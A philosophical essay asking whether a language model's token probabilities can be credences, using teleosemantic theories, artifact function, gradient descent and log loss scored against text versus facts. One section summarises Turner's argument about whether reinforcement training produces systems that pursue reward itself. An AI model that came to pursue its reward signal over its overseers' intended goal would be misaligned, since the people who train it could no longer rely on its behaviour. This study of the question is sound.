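Jerry Fodor objected that if all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are flies, selection for snapping at such things is also selection for snapping at flies. Even where some of those things are not flies, selection favoured the whole chain of events from seeing the dark thing to digesting it. Millikan, Neander and Shea each have a rule for using one link in the chain to settle what the frog's internal state represents, but they pick different links. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving such contents unsettled. The dispute matters for networks because a state with the function of being accurate has to be accurate about something. If training rewards matching the text and matching the facts in the same cases, the training history may not determine which of the two the state has the function of matching.

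### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no past, so no part of him has a selected-effect function. On the standard teleosemantic theories he therefore has no beliefs, and nothing in his head is true or false. Many people find this incredible. A network that matched a trained one by accident would be in the same position. Ordinary copies of a trained network are not, because Davidson's story requires that Swampman wasn't copied from anything.

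Neander and Millikan reply that the intuition is mistaken. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye comes about without selection or a designer, so we see functions wherever we see such intricacy, even in a story that rules them out. They compare representation with water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H<sub>2</sub>O, though such water was impossible. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature cannot refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who doubt that a theory can reduce representation to selection and also allow representation without selection.

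Other philosophers define function without appeal to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman would then have functions. Applied to networks, however, this proposal would give the trained network and its accidental twin the same functions, so those functions would not come from training. On Shea's theory, Swampman has no functions at first but could acquire them once his behaviour had helped him survive or he had learned from feedback.

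The Swampman objection is strongest when it concerns consciousness. If Swampman's brain gives him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a representation. It is much easier to accept that his heart has no function yet. The objection is therefore weaker against the claim that training gives a network's probabilities a function than against the claim that training gives the network a mind.

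### What would make 0.7 correct?

Suppose the frog's burst were replaced with a signal that varies in strength, so that 0.7 stands for 70 per cent confidence that the thing is food. Whether or not the thing turns out to be food, the outcome doesn't make 0.7 correct. Tang writes in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* that the question of how causal and teleological theories could cover credences has "received scant attention", and the literature is still small.

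The simplest extension of Millikan's theory would treat any signal above 0.5 as meaning "food". Tang objects that signals of 0.7 and 0.8 would then have the same condition for success, which leaves no reason for an animal to have both. Partial confidence can also lead to success when the proposition is false. In his companion paper, *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), for example, Ida believes a proposition with strength 0.5 and accepts a bet that pays her $500 if the proposition is false and otherwise costs nothing.

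One remedy is to make the number part of what the state represents. Lennertz (2025) describes the view that a credence of 0.5 that a package has arrived is a belief that its arrival is 50 per cent probable. Such a belief is true or false, so the older theories could apply to it. But the view runs into trouble if the belief is about physical chance. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which. Your credence in heads should be 0.5, although you know that the physical chance is 0 or 1. Schwarz discusses a proposal that avoids this problem by making the belief about how strongly the evidence supports the proposition, but a frog may not be capable of such a belief.

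Alternatively, the frog represents only "food there", and the number measures how confident it is. The signal's function might then be to occur on occasions 70 per cent of which involve food. Tang rejects a version of this idea because the trick coin, if it has two heads, lands heads every time you give heads 0.5. A defender could instead count across many trick coins. But selection would also favour telling likelier food from less likely food, which matching frequencies does not require. Suppose half the specks in a pond are fast and half are slow, and that 50 per cent of the fast ones and 10 per cent of the slow ones are food. A frog that gives every speck 0.3 matches the frequencies perfectly, and so does a frog that gives fast specks 0.5 and slow ones 0.1. If a frog loses one unit per snap and gains four from food, the first frog snaps at everything and nets 0.2 units per speck on average.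 The second ignores the slow specks and nets 0.5.

Accuracy on each occasion does distinguish the two frogs, whose average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. On this option, the signal is supposed to be as close as possible to 1 when there is food and to 0 when there isn't. Tang doesn't consider this option, but a thing can perform its function more or less well, as hearts do. However, whenever there is food, a signal of 1 would have been more accurate than 0.7. So the function has to belong first to the mechanism that produces the signals, which keeps its average Brier score low by giving 0.7 to things that are food 70 per cent of the time. A single signal of 0.7 then gets its function from the mechanism.

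Natural selection, though, favours frogs that eat. It doesn't compute Brier scores, so the explanation has to appeal to the consumer's success. Tang argues that a match between credence and probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for that success. An animal that is 0.7 confident of food on its right may go right and find it, even if the true probability was 0.75. It may also risk going left for better food and find nothing, even if 0.7 was exactly right. This is true of single occasions, but a consumer's average success can still depend on how closely its credences match the probabilities.

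How much success depends on the exact probabilities varies with the consumer. A frog that snaps at anything above 0.25 treats 0.7 and 0.8 alike, so selection through that frog's meals cannot favour one over the other. The difference can matter if the stakes vary from one occasion to the next. If all stakes are equally likely, as in the earlier calculation about precautions, the average loss from acting on a probability is half its Brier score. Giving 0.8 to events that happen 70 per cent of the time then adds 0.005 to the average loss, so selection for success is also selection for accuracy.

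Tang raises a further problem for anyone who settles for a rough match, which is that a true probability of 0.8 fits credences of 0.79 and 0.81 equally well. Part of Millikan's theory that Tang doesn't use could help here. She assigns contents to a whole system of signals by a rule. In honey bee dances, for example, the length of one part of the dance corresponds to the distance of the nectar. A scale of confidence could work the same way, with each strength of signal corresponding to a frequency, even if selection never compared 0.79 with 0.81.

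### Probabilities in the brain

Neuroscientists have found some candidates for graded states of this kind. Shea's *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2014) discusses a model by Beck and colleagues of how macaques judge movement. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move in one direction while the rest move at random, and earns a reward for moving its eyes in the shared direction. According to the model, the firing pattern in one brain area, MT, represents a probability for every possible direction at each instant. A second area, LIP, accumulates this evidence over time. The brain then works out the most probable direction, and the eyes move that way.

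The eye movement depends only on which direction comes out on top, but the degrees matter for combining the evidence. Suppose there are just two directions, equally likely at the start. One glimpse supports "right" with a probability of 0.7, and a separate, independent glimpse supports "left" with 0.9. The odds in favour of right are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{7}{27},$$

which is a probability of about 0.21, so the monkey should look left. If the first glimpse had produced an exaggerated 0.95, the odds would have been 19 to 9 in favour of right, and the monkey would have looked the wrong way more often than not. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and in the model LIP neurons do the calculation simply by adding up the activity of MT neurons.

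Shea argues that correlation alone doesn't make these patterns represent probabilities, because firing in LIP also correlates with the light on the retina and with the coming eye movement. He singles out the probabilities because they explain how the monkey gets nearly as much reward as it could, and feedback from reward stabilised the arrangement. That feedback only marked each eye movement as right or wrong. So if he is correct, yes-or-no feedback can give a graded state its function, provided success depends on the state's degree.

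But the pattern's function might be to carry expected reward (a direction's probability times the size of its reward) rather than probability. The experiment couldn't separate the two, because every direction earned the same reward and so they rose and fell together. Other experiments found that rewards strongly affect firing in LIP, which Shea took to suggest that the pattern there represents expected reward. A state that represents expected reward could guide choices well without being a credence.

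Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, describes evidence from a study in which van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's visual cortex as they judged the tilt of a striped patch. The researchers used the scans to estimate the uncertainty about the tilt in the cortical activity on each trial. When this uncertainty was lower, people's answers varied less, even for patches with the same tilt. Ned Block objects that being sensitive to uncertainty is not the same as representing it. The roots of pea plants, for example, respond to how variable the nutrients in the soil are, but it would be controversial to say that the plants represent this variability.

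Gross gives two possible answers to Block without choosing between them. One is that the states in the visual cortex plausibly meet Shea's conditions for representing probabilities. The other is that perhaps they represent only the tilt, and the probability is a degree of confidence in it. In that case, nothing has to represent a probability, and the state is a confidence of 0.7 because of how the rest of the system uses it. A number that nothing used in that way would not be a degree of confidence, however closely it matched the frequencies.

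## Whether a network's functions come from its designers or from its training

Nobody designed the frog's visual system, so its functions can only come from natural selection or learning. A network could similarly get functions from its training, but it is also an artifact, and people usually say that an artifact's function is whatever its makers intended. The developers of a language model choose its architecture, training text and loss. Gradient descent then sets the weights, and the developers usually can't say what a particular weight does. If the model's probabilities are inaccurate, they may fail the developers' standard, the one set by training, or both.

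### What gives an artifact its function

Karen Neander explains the functions of artifacts differently from those of organs. Wings needed a long history of selection to acquire their function, but a hammer has its function as soon as somebody designs it to deliver a hard blow. The heel of a shoe gets the same function when its owner uses it to bang in a nail. On this view, a device can have a function without ever working. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of an inventor who claimed in 2013 to have built a time machine. Newspapers doubted that the machine worked, but they didn't question what it was for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the drawback of a theory based only on intentions is that it can't easily separate a thing's proper function from whatever people happen to do with it.

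If this theory is right, a company that builds a language model to be a useful assistant gives it that function before anyone has tested it. We can conclude much less from the theory about the model's parts. A watchmaker has a purpose in mind for each wheel of a watch, but, as Ruyant points out in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, nobody sets a language model's parameters with an interpretation in mind.

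Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, require more than an intention. They start from the use plan, a series of actions with objects that achieves a goal, such as filling a pot with water and a filter with coffee grounds to make coffee. Someone is justified in calling a capacity of an object its function if she believes, and can justify believing, that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. She must also have passed the plan on to others or learned it from them. One object can have different functions in different plans. Aspirin, for example, is a painkiller in a plan of occasional high doses and a blood thinner in a plan of low daily doses.

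In a chatbot, a program picks each word at random in proportion to the language model's probabilities, so they serve as the odds in a lottery. An engineer who uses the same probabilities to flag unreliable answers treats them as degrees of confidence, and she can justify this by checking them against how often the answers are right. So the same number can have the function of measuring confidence in one application and not in another, even though the model's weights and training are identical.

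Beth Preston instead bases a thing's proper function on why people keep making things of that kind. Plates have the proper function of holding food because people keep making them for that purpose. Plates also work as saucers for plant pots, but Preston counts this separately, as a role they play in a larger system. She does not think intentions come first, since people form the intention to make plates only in cultures that already have them. Her theory has trouble with new inventions, which have no predecessors, and with charms such as the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet against the evil eye. If amulets have never protected anyone, protection can't explain why people make more of them.

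Companies copy a language model's finished weights onto many machines, and developers reuse its architecture, loss and way of preparing text for the next model. They do both mainly because the models are useful. Low log loss plays a part, since developers use it to check whether training is going well, but customers never see it. Preston's theory therefore supports "producing useful text" as the function of the whole model more directly than "giving accurate probabilities".

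Ruth Millikan also allows a new thing to derive a function from whatever produced it. If a chameleon's skin turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before, that shade is still supposed to match the background, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background. Millikan treats intentions similarly, so a can opener of a new design is supposed to open cans because its designer intended it to, even if it never opens one. Gradient descent resembles the chameleon's mechanism. Its designers built it to lower a loss, so the weights it produces could derive the function of keeping the loss low, although nobody intended any individual weight. On this account, the weights' function comes from the designers' intention, but only through the loss.

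### Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

The strictest selection accounts require a population whose members vary and reproduce. A developer could train a network that way by making a hundred slightly different copies, testing them all on the same text, copying the best one and starting again. Gradient descent instead keeps a single network and calculates which change will reduce its loss. For example, if a network has only one weight $w$ and a loss of $(w-3)^2$, the slope at $w=1$ is $-4$, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4. The algorithm makes this change without first testing a network with a weight of 1.4. This seems closer to an engineer calculating an improvement than to selective breeding.

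Still, the calculation starts from errors the network actually made, and later steps correct earlier ones that went too far. With a step size of 0.6, the weight jumps from 1 to 3.4, where the slope has the opposite sign, and the next step brings it back to 2.92. The weight ends up near 3 because of its effects on the loss. If breeding would have led to the same weight for the same reason, it would be odd to say that only breeding could give the weight a function.

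Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think language models more clearly undergo something like learning than the relevant kind of selection. They suggest one could argue that the models are selected to the same degree as other artifacts, because developers make so many choices in producing them. For instance, developers abandon bad training runs and keep the best saved version of a network. But this selects among whole networks, and it does little to explain why one activation inside the network has the effects it has.

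They add that, on some prominent theories, learning is enough without selection. Fred Dretske thought that a state could acquire a function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates, and gradient descent does something very similar. Let $a$ be an activation in the network's last block, and let $w_k$ be the weight that connects it to the logit for token $k$. The slope of the log loss is

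$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=(p_k-y_k)\,a ,$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability and $y_k$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. Suppose that $a$ is 1 when the text is about a cat sitting down and 0 otherwise, and that "mat" follows in 70 per cent of such contexts. As long as the model gives "mat" a probability below 0.7, the activation gains influence over the word, because the two go together more often than the model's probabilities imply.

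Dretske's own definition of indicating required certainty, which a 70 per cent correlation does not provide. Nicholas Shea's theory only requires a correlation that helps to explain how feedback stabilised the system's success, so it fits the example better. The formula also shows that the feedback is narrow, because the algorithm only compares the model's output with the word "mat", even though the activation also correlates with cats sitting down.

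Justin Garson's proposal lies between these accounts. It requires that some things persist and others don't because of their effects, but it doesn't require copying. Plain gradient descent only makes weights larger or smaller, without discarding any. Many developers, however, add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one ten-thousandth, a weight with no effect on the loss falls to 37 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps, and to less than a hundredth of one per cent after 100,000. A weight that helps to predict text keeps its size because the gradient updates offset the decay.

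So a network trained with weight decay comes close to meeting Garson's condition. But a network trained without weight decay might predict text almost as well, and it is hard to believe that it would have no functions at all. The learning accounts avoid that result, and they are the most natural basis for saying that training gives a network's states functions.

### Copied weights and lucky weights

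After training, a company may copy the weights to thousands of machines. The copies were never trained themselves, but training explains why they have their weights, just as it does for the original. If the original's states got functions from learning, there is no good reason to deny that the copies' states have them too. Training does not explain the weights of a network that got the same ones by chance from a random-number generator. The table compares what the main theories imply if someone then finds such a network and puts it to use.

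| Source of function | First network from a new recipe | Copy of a trained network | Lucky network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (Neander on artifacts) | Has the function its designers intend | Same | Has one as soon as someone intends to use it |
| Use plan (Houkes and Vermaas) | Has one if the developers can justify their plan | Same | Has one once someone has tested it and shared a plan |
| Reproduction (Preston) | No proper function yet | Has one if people copy it for its effects | No proper function until people copy it for its effects |
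| Learning from feedback (Dretske, Shea) | Has functions from its training | Has the same functions | None until it learns from feedback |

Suppose that a network's random starting weights happen to be the best possible, and that its developers, who don't know this, train it on a trillion words. Individual batches of text push the weights slightly off, later batches push them back, and the weights end up almost exactly where they started. Training has kept the weights at these values, although it didn't produce them. Biologists allow for something similar when selection has stopped changing a trait but still weeds out harmful mutations. On Shea's theory, a function can come from whatever stabilises an outcome, so this network's states could have functions too.

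A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' ancestors flew, but penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which only recent selection determines a trait's function. If the same is true of learning, a chatbot's earlier training on text may not determine what function its probabilities have now. That function would depend on which effects the most recent training preserved or changed. This problem doesn't arise for a base model that developers copy and release without further training.

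### When designers and training disagree

Developers who want a useful assistant might train a model with log loss because it works well on huge amounts of text. Suppose their corpus contains many quizzes, so that "What is the capital of Peru?" is followed by another question in 70 per cent of cases and by an answer in 30 per cent. A model that gives another question a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611. A model that gives it 0.01, and so almost always answers, has an expected loss of 3.227. Training therefore rewards the first model's behaviour, even though a model that usually responds to this question with another question is a poor assistant.

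The two standards can apply to different things, since the developers' intention concerns the product, while the loss shaped the probabilities inside it. A heart is supposed to pump blood even if its owner's ancestors survived for many other reasons. Likewise, a model's probabilities could be supposed to match the text even if the model as a whole is supposed to help people. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by doing so. Describing the world correctly might be an ultimate function, but a developer's wish for correct descriptions doesn't show that training on quizzes gave the probabilities that function.

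The conflict is sharper when both standards apply to the same number. Suppose that developers want a model to state its confidence in each answer, and they mean the percentage to be its chance of being right. They reward it with $c$ points for stating a confidence $c$ when the answer is right, and take away $c$ points when it is wrong. If the answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is

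$$0.7c-0.3c=0.4c .$$

Like absolute error, this rule is improper, so training will push the model towards 100% on every question that it gets right more often than not. If the chance of being right is 0.7, an output of "100%" is a mistake if the number's function comes from the developers' intention, but not if it comes from the history of learning, because training rewarded that output. In Houkes and Vermaas' theory, the outcome depends on what the developers know. Once they have worked out that the rule pushes the model towards 100%, they can no longer justify the belief that the percentage shows the chance of being right.

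If the designers reward only correct answers and the model writes its percentage afterwards, training has no systematic effect on the percentage. The designers still intend it to measure confidence, but this reward does not tie it to whether the answer is correct. It resembles the nazar, an amulet that its makers intend to ward off the evil eye but that has no record of doing so.

Artiga argues that neither intention nor reproduction is enough for a clear case of artifact function. Intention alone can't account for effects that nobody planned, such as the way a totem pole strengthens a tribe's identity, and reproduction alone can't account for the first zipper, which was meant to join two pieces of cloth before there were any others. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced things of that kind partly because they had a certain effect, and someone in control of the thing also intends that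 effect. On this test the percentages in both examples are marginal cases at best, since only the intention is present. A model's percentages come much closer to a paradigm case when its developers want accurate confidence and also reward it with a proper scoring rule.

### Do the designers decide what a model's words mean?

Some philosophers use design intentions to explain how a chatbot's sentences can be true or false. Steffen Koch argues that a name in a model's output refers to a person because the model picked it up from people who used it for that person. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this explanation, because training uses posts only as data about which words follow which. Its evidence includes ChatGPT's own answers about how it works, which are a weak source. The essay argues that the model's sentences are still true or false because its designers made it to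 produce true answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but its reading of 70.3 degrees is true if it works as intended. On this account, an accidental duplicate of the model, with no designers and no training on human writing, would not be stating truths.

Ruyant also starts from what the makers did, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares a language model to a map. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing it, because what a map represents depends on norms for its proper use. He thinks the makers of a language model set such norms when they filter out insults, favour text that resembles Wikipedia and tune the model to be helpful. The model therefore represents a class of appropriate text. If it continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the token stands for the English word, not for a kind of astronomical object. Ruyant agrees with those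 who say that tracking the truth is not one of a language model's functions.

On his view, a probability of 0.9 for "planet" concerns which words could properly come next, not a degree of confidence about Venus, and a false continuation would be an error only if it was also inappropriate. One of his reasons is that tokens are often meaningless fragments, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". But sentences can refer to things even though the letters in them don't. He also argues that a model trained on text rather than on measurements of the world must represent text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a good reply to this kind of argument. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet their thoughts are about uranium.

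They also report that developers commonly tell human raters to reward truthfulness. That makes it difficult to leave truth out of the norms for chatbots, even if Ruyant is right about models that only predict text. But developers could want true sentences without caring how the network's numbers produce them, so the instructions to raters don't show that developers meant the probabilities inside a chatbot to be accurate about the world.

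Even a clear intention on the designers' part would not be enough to give a model credences. A screen at a weather station can show a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the figure can be wrong, but nobody thinks the screen is 70 per cent confident. The figure gets its meaning from the people who built and read the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theory of where meaning originally comes from would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on someone's intentions. Functions that come from learning avoid this circularity, even if people arranged the training. A trainer decides which behaviour earns a dog a biscuit, but the expectations the dog learns are its own. If training gives a network credences, it must do so through functions that come from learning.

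### A score that shapes a network need not be its goal

A network trained to minimise log loss need not want a low log loss, and a claim about its function doesn't assume that it does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes behaviour more likely if it led to reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was processing rubbish and bins when the reward came, so training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Training would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if the robot was already acting on such a plan.

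Turner disputes the common reply that training will produce systems that seek reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Evolution, Turner argues, selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always goes with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

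Turner does not rule out that a trained system could come to value reward. The essay covers methods that adjust a system's choices directly from reward, and Turner had not yet worked out what changes when the system starts as a language model. But the essay applies a similar lesson to loss signals, which also change a network without specifying what it should pursue. Ordinary training on text is a clear example, because the network receives the text as input but never the loss. The training algorithm computes the loss outside the network and uses it to change the weights.

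None of this counts against a claim about function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, though it has no goals. If a network's probabilities have the function of being accurate, they have it because accuracy helped to explain how training shaped them, and the network need not represent accuracy or care about it. Turner's argument does rule out a quick inference to the stronger claim that the network itself aims at accuracy, as Joyce says a rational believer must. The example of the red object, like Fodor's pond in which every small, dark, moving thing is a fly, raises a problem for both claims if the true continuation of a sentence is nearly always also the common one.

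### Four questions about a trained network

Networks differ in what their training rewards and in what happens to their numbers afterwards. Whether a number in a network has the function of a credence depends on four questions.

1. *What is scored?* The rule may compare a probability with the next word, an event in the world, a rater's approval or the correctness of the model's own answer. Training can give a state the function of being accurate about rain only if the feedback depended, directly or indirectly, on whether it rained.

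2. *Is the rule proper?* An improper rule can reward "100%" for an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The number would then have a history of success at something other than accuracy.

3. *Did the score shape the state?* A developer can compute a Brier score for any number after training ends, but that only measures how accurate the number is. For the score to give the number a function, feedback from it must have helped to make the number what it is.

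4. *Does anything use the state as a degree of confidence?* A later part of the network might weigh it against other evidence, or a model might give a firm answer when the number is high and look something up when it is low. If a program only uses the number to draw the next word at random, 0.7 makes a word come up seven times in ten, and nothing treats it as being fairly sure.

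## The token probabilities of a model trained only to predict text

A base model is the easiest network to judge by those four questions. Its developers trained it on found text with log loss and then stopped. Log loss is strictly proper, and its feedback shaped the token probabilities directly. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the rule scores predictions about the world that the text describes or only predictions about the text.

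### How close log loss comes to a measure of inaccuracy

Accuracy-first philosophers measure how far a person's credences are from an ideal set that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Keeling and Street describe the training loss similarly. The algorithm compares the model's probabilities with a distribution that assigns 1 to the token that came next and 0 to every other token, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two.

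Take the earlier example in which "chair" follows "The cat sat on the", and the model had given "mat" 0.665, "chair" 0.245 and "train" 0.090. Its log loss of 1.41 is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the ideal, because a distribution with all its weight on one token has no entropy. Its Brier score, added up over the three tokens, is

$$(1-0.245)^2+(0-0.665)^2+(0-0.090)^2=1.02 .$$

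Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and both are zero only if the model gave "chair" a probability of 1. Log loss doesn't depend on how the model divided the 0.755 it gave to "mat" and "train" between them. The Brier score does, and would have been 0.86 if the model had divided it evenly.

Because log loss is proper, training favours accurate probabilities as well as the right choice of most likely word. Suppose again that "mat" follows in 70 per cent of cases, and compare a network that gives it a probability of 0.7 with one that gives it 0.99. If each had to name a single word, both would name "mat" and be right 70 per cent of the time. But if all other words are counted as one outcome, the first network's expected log loss is 0.61 and the second's is 1.39. Giving "mat" 0.8 would raise the first network's expected loss by 0.03.

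The frog's graded signal could become accurate only through the success of whatever used it. Gradient descent is more direct. It computes a proper score for the probabilities themselves and adjusts the network to improve that score. If learning from feedback can give a state a function at all, it is hard to deny that a base model's probabilities are supposed to match something in degree.

### When most writers are wrong

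The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, though many people believe that it is. Suppose that a corpus often contains the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall is", that the next token is always "visible" or "invisible", and that 80 per cent of the writers chose "visible". A model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.8 has an expected log loss of

$$-0.8\log 0.8-0.2\log 0.2=0.50$$

nats, the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. A model that gave "visible" a well-informed 0.01 would have an expected loss of 3.69 nats. The ranking reverses if we treat the same two numbers as credences that the wall is visible and score them against the facts.

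| Probability given to "visible" | Expected log loss on the text | Log loss as a credence that the wall is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.01 |

Another proper rule, such as the Brier score (where lower is better), would give the same result. A probability of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16 on the text and a score of 0.64 against the facts, while a probability of 0.01 has scores of 0.78 and 0.0001. If a model began training with a probability of 0.01, the algorithm would raise it to 0.8.

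A good model doesn't give "visible" the same probability everywhere, because it learns which writers are likely to make the mistake. Suppose that three quarters of these passages come from popular writing, where 95 per cent say "visible", and one quarter from reference works, where 35 per cent do. The overall share is still 80 per cent. A model that can tell the two kinds of writing apart will give "visible" a probability of 0.95 in popular writing and 0.35 in reference works, which lowers its expected loss from 0.50 to 0.31. A spelling error earlier in the passage could also raise the probability of "visible" by suggesting a careless writer, although it is no evidence about the wall.

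The loss is lowest for a model that matches the text, even when the common word is false, as in cases like the wall. When the common continuation is also true, training can look as if it selects for truth as well, as in Fodor's pond. On Shea's theory, what a state represents depends on which correlation explains the system's success. A match between the probabilities and the text explains a low loss in every case, while a match with the facts explains it only when the writers got the facts right.

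Light on the retina is only a means by which Neander's frog responds to the world, since a pattern of light with no fly behind it would have left the frog hungry. Text does not play that role in a model's training, because nothing there corresponds to going hungry. The loss depends only on the next word, which a false sentence supplies just as well as a true one.

### Fitting the text and being true

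In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this gap to argue that a base model has no beliefs. They first argue that we can learn from a model that Paris is the capital of France without the model knowing it, so this doesn't show that the model has the belief that knowledge requires. We can also learn from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

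They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. They argue that these states still aren't beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false. You make no mistake by imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but you do by believing it, even if the extra confidence helps you in the kitchen. In their view, a base model's states are supposed to help assign the right probabilities to the next token, so they are correct if they help the model fit the training text. A false but simple picture of the world would therefore be fine if it made the text easier to learn. Since being false doesn't by itself make these states defective, they aren't beliefs.

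The argument covers credences too, since a credence is the strength of a belief. It also affects whether a base model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and his co-authors point out that text from many writers contradicts itself, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Suppose people tend to agree with whatever they are asked, so that "yes" follows 60 per cent of the time both when the question is whether the wall is visible and when it is whether the wall is not visible. A model that matches this text gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times.

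These are the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 that Joyce's dominance argument rejects, because 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth whatever the facts are. But moving to 0.5 would raise the model's expected log loss on each question from 0.673 to 0.693, so a base model would predict its text less well. Hofweber and colleagues accordingly apply Joyce's argument only to models that have truth as an aim, for instance because developers tuned them for truthfulness. They also report related work in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled how coherent the text was. The model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective in models, but a network that simply matched its text would show the same pattern.

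They allow one exception that needs no further training. If developers deliberately choose a corpus for its truth, the model's states might have truth as part of their purpose, but not if the corpus is true by accident. This distinction is hard to defend on a learning account of function. One company might check every sentence in its corpus while another happens to collect the same sentences without checking. If both start from the same random weights and train in the same order, gradient descent makes identical changes to the two networks, for identical reasons. Only the developers' intentions differ, and such intentions aren't enough to produce credences. The forecast on a weather station's screen is also intended to be accurate, but the screen isn't confident of rain.

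### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view of base models by asking what could connect a network's states to things in the world. The model's proximate function is next-token prediction, and the standards for success are internal to language because the model only has to predict the right tokens reliably enough. This may be enough to connect words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried", but it seems inadequate to make a state accurate or inaccurate about bachelors.

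A base model might also have an ultimate function that involves the world, such as describing real events correctly, but something in its learning has to supply that function. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière seem sympathetic to the idea that models trained only to predict text lack such functions. But looking back on their paper after its publication in 2026, they write that text prediction alone "may sometimes be enough" to provide them, most plausibly in formal domains such as board games.

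A model trained on records of games can lower its loss by learning the rules. Suppose a position allows ten legal moves and players choose each of them equally often. A model that spreads its probability evenly over those ten moves has an expected log loss of $\log 10$, or 2.30. If it cannot tell them from ten illegal moves and spreads its probability evenly over all twenty, its loss is $\log 20$, or 3.00. If the records contain only legal games, every recorded move is allowed by the rules, so the records contain no equivalent of a popular falsehood. Predicting tokens then gives rise to another function, predicting legal moves, which concerns the game as well as the notation.

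But the token probabilities in this example are not credences about what is legal. The better model gives each legal move a probability of 0.1, although each is certainly legal. This probability depends on both what the rules permit and how often players make the move. If some part of the network has the function of representing what is legal, it must be an internal state that helps produce these probabilities.

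Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can briefly give a base model a function that involves the world. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical codes, then asked for the code of a new colour word. The answer is right or wrong about the colour, whatever words usually follow in the corpus. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that learning from a prompt works like a temporary form of gradient descent, even though the weights stay the same.

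A prompt is a weaker basis for a function than training. Its examples can set any standard. If a user lists three popular myths and then writes "From the Moon, the Great Wall is", the word that fits the pattern is "visible". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require that the prompt call for a true answer, at least implicitly. Even then, no algorithm scores the model's answer against the facts or corrects the probabilities that led to it. The user has set a standard for the answer, much as someone who buys a thermometer expects it to be accurate.

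### Credences about the next word

A defender can retreat to the more modest claim that 0.8 for "visible" may be a degree of confidence that the word "visible" comes next, rather than a degree of confidence about the Great Wall. That the word comes next is a proposition like any other, and log loss scores the probability against whether it is true.

The retreat avoids much of the argument from Hofweber and his co-authors. They contrast fitting the text with being true, but a claim about the text is true if it fits the text. A text is part of the world, and a person can have beliefs about what it says next. A quiz show contestant might have to guess the top answer to a survey question about the Great Wall. She can be 80 per cent confident that the top answer was "visible" and 99 per cent confident that the wall can't be seen. Both are credences and can be inaccurate.

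Coherence is no longer a difficulty either. Softmax makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1, and they extend to longer texts by multiplication. After a context $s$, the probability of two tokens in a row is

$$p(t_1,t_2\mid s)=p(t_1\mid s)\,p(t_2\mid s,t_1).$$

If "on" has a probability of 0.5, and "the" has a probability of 0.6 after it, then "on the" has a probability of 0.3. The probabilities of all two-token continuations add up to 1, as do those of all continuations of any given longer length. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after a question and also 0.6 after its negation, the two probabilities don't conflict, because they are about different texts.

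Once training is over, it is unclear what such a credence is about. In training, the text already contains the next word. When a program generates text with the model, there is no next word until the program draws one, and with plain sampling it draws each word with the probability that the model gave it. A model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.8 therefore matches the chances perfectly, and so would a model that gave it 0.3. Bob was in the same position at the edge of the chasm, because his chance of getting across was whatever he thought it was. Since the model's credence always matches the chances, we have no way to say that 0.3 is a mistake.

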